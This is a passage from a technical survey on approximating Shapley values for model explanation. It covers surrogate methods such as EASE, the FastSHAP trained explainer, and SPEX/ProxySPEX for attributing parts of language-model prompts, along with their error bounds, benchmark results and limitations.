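For the tree that missed $C$, this means never drawing a coalition without $C$. Nobody knows the errors in advance, so Liu and colleagues' method, EASE, uses 20% of its queries for a pilot sample, chooses a probability for each coalition size from the results, and then draws the remaining coalitions. It also fits the surrogate to minimise the error formula above instead of the ordinary prediction error. The resulting estimate is the most precise that EASE's candidate surrogates and sampling probabilities allow, but only as far as the pilot sample can identify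 the best ones.

On six tasks with 16 to 101 players and up to 200 queries per player, a version of EASE with a nearly additive surrogate had the lowest error at most budgets. The gains were clear for image patches and for valuing training data from the 50 US states, but Regression MSR came close on three tabular tasks. In simulated games, EASE's lead over Regression MSR shrank as single inputs and pairs accounted for more of the value. This agrees with the formula, since a simple surrogate then leaves less error for better sampling to reduce.

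### When structure beats joining orders

Joining orders have the advantage of comparing coalitions that differ by one input. Such coalitions often have similar values, so the contributions vary little. A surrogate that fits well overall can still have errors that are large compared with these contributions.

A rough threshold follows from the formula for the leading error. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of an input's contributions in random joining orders, and let $\delta$ be the typical leftover error, assumed to be similar for all coalitions. With $m$ queries, joining orders give about $m/n$ contributions per input, so the variance of each score is $n\sigma^2/m$. For a corrected surrogate that draws every size from 1 to $n-1$ equally often, it is about $2H\delta^2/m$, where $H = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}$. The surrogate is more precise if

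$$\delta < \sigma\sqrt{\frac{n}{2H}}.$$

The leftover error can be up to about 1.3 times $\sigma$ for 10 inputs and about 3 times $\sigma$ for 100 inputs. An analyst can estimate $\delta$ from coalitions not used in the fitting, and $\sigma$ from a few joining orders.

Held-back coalitions also show whether the assumed structure is wrong. *TN-SHAP-G* checks this using the share of the variance in $v$ across these coalitions that the surrogate explains, and this share closely tracked the accuracy of the scores. If the surrogate is within $\varepsilon$ of $v$ on every coalition, each score is within $2\varepsilon$ of its exact value, because a score averages differences between two values. Testing a sample of coalitions can't establish that the surrogate is this close on all of them. A uniform sample is a particularly poor test because nearly all its coalitions contain about half the inputs,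 so it is better to draw all sizes equally often.

Another check compares $g(N) - g(\emptyset)$ with $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, which takes at most two queries. A difference means that the surrogate's scores have the wrong total. The check is useless for methods such as OddSHAP that force the two to agree. For corrected surrogates, if the correction for some input is many standard errors from 0, the surrogate's own score for that input is biased.

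### Explainers trained on many examples

All these surrogates have to be fitted again for every prediction. A trained explainer is a network that learns to output the scores for any example directly. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train one without ever computing a Shapley value. For an example $x$ with value function $v_x$, the network outputs scores $\phi_i(x;\theta)$, and training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to minimise

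$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\left(v_x(S) - v_x(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x;\theta)\right)^2\right],$$

where $S$ follows KernelSHAP's weights. This is KernelSHAP's regression averaged over the data. In the tabular experiments, each example needed only 32 to 64 coalitions at a time, because the network also learns from similar examples. If the scores have the wrong total, FastSHAP spreads the difference equally over the inputs, which can only bring them closer to the true values.

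On tables with 12 to 96 inputs, one pass through FastSHAP's network was as accurate as KernelSHAP with 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations. The best sampling method, which pairs each order of adding inputs with its reverse, needed 200 to 500 evaluations to match it. FastSHAP explained 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each divided into 196 patches, in 0.04 minutes, while KernelSHAP took 454 minutes. But FastSHAP took 694 minutes to train, so it saved time only after about 1,500 images. On Imagenette, a dataset of larger photographs, it broke even after about 135.

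The saving in computation comes with a weaker guarantee. The scores are guaranteed to be exact only for examples from the training distribution, given unlimited data and a flexible enough network. Jethani and colleagues also measured accuracy only on held-out data from the same datasets. An explainer trained on one hospital's scans could produce plausible but wrong scores for another's. Running it for longer would not correct them, whereas a sampling estimate improves with more queries.

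The sum of FastSHAP's scores before adjustment also offers a partial check. It should be close to $v_x(N) - v_x(\emptyset)$, and a large gap is a warning sign. For important cases, an analyst can treat the network's scores as an additive surrogate and sample the leftover errors, as in Regression MSR. This removes the bias even for unfamiliar examples, but may take many queries if the scores are far off.

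### Prompts for language models

A prompt can contain thousands of words, and each query requires a run of the language model. The simplest way to reduce the number of inputs is to score sentences or passages instead of words, which might turn a prompt of 20,000 words into 50 inputs. But this changes what the scores mean, because a group's Shapley value is generally not the sum of its members' values, as we saw when we merged two inputs in $12ABC$. Different ways of dividing the same prompt can therefore lead to different conclusions about which part mattered.

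The alternative is to keep many inputs and assume that few interactions matter. *SPEX* (2025) uses techniques from error-correcting codes to find the largest Fourier terms and can handle about 1,000 inputs. For 100 inputs, it needs about 20,000 model runs to find interactions among up to five of them. That is far fewer than the 75 million possible sets of five, but still too many runs for many uses.

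*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs about tenfold by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, so that if three words interact strongly, pairs of them probably do too. In tests on film reviews and captioned images, removing one input from one of the largest interactions that SPEX found gave another of those interactions more than 80% of the time. ProxySPEX masks random sets of inputs, fits boosted trees to the model's outputs, and keeps the largest Fourier terms. Boosted trees are good at finding hierarchical interactions because they build a large interaction one split at a time. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. A formula then gives the Shapley values from these terms.

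| Data | Inputs | Model |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 256–512 words | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA questions on several articles | 64–128 sentences | Llama 3.1 8B |
| DROP questions on a paragraph | 256–512 words | Llama 3 8B |
| MS-COCO captioned images | 60–85 patches and words | CLIP |

Butler and colleagues judged each method by how well it predicted the model's output for 1,000 new masked versions of the same input. Averaged over the datasets, ProxySPEX did about 15% to 25% better than a lasso without interactions. The lasso soon stopped improving with more runs, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. Removing the inputs ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than removing those the lasso selected. However, the largest budget, $8n\log_2 n$ runs, is 36,864 runs for a text of 512 words and 3,072 for one of 64 sentences. The language models in these tests had only 8 billion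 parameters, and the same number of runs on a leading model would cost far more.

These tests don't measure errors in Shapley values. Butler and colleagues cite a finding that SHAP scores, used as an additive formula, predict masked outputs worse than a constant does. The scores could still be correct, because random masking, like any uniform sample of coalitions, mostly tests mid-sized ones. For the same reason, a surrogate that predicts outputs on half-masked prompts well may still give inaccurate Shapley values.

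There is also little evidence that the interactions match human judgement. *SPEX* reports that its results on HotpotQA agree with human annotations of the supporting facts. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), a review from November, objects that the annotators marked a plain set of words, which is hard to compare with interactions, and that the method has been tested on only a few datasets.
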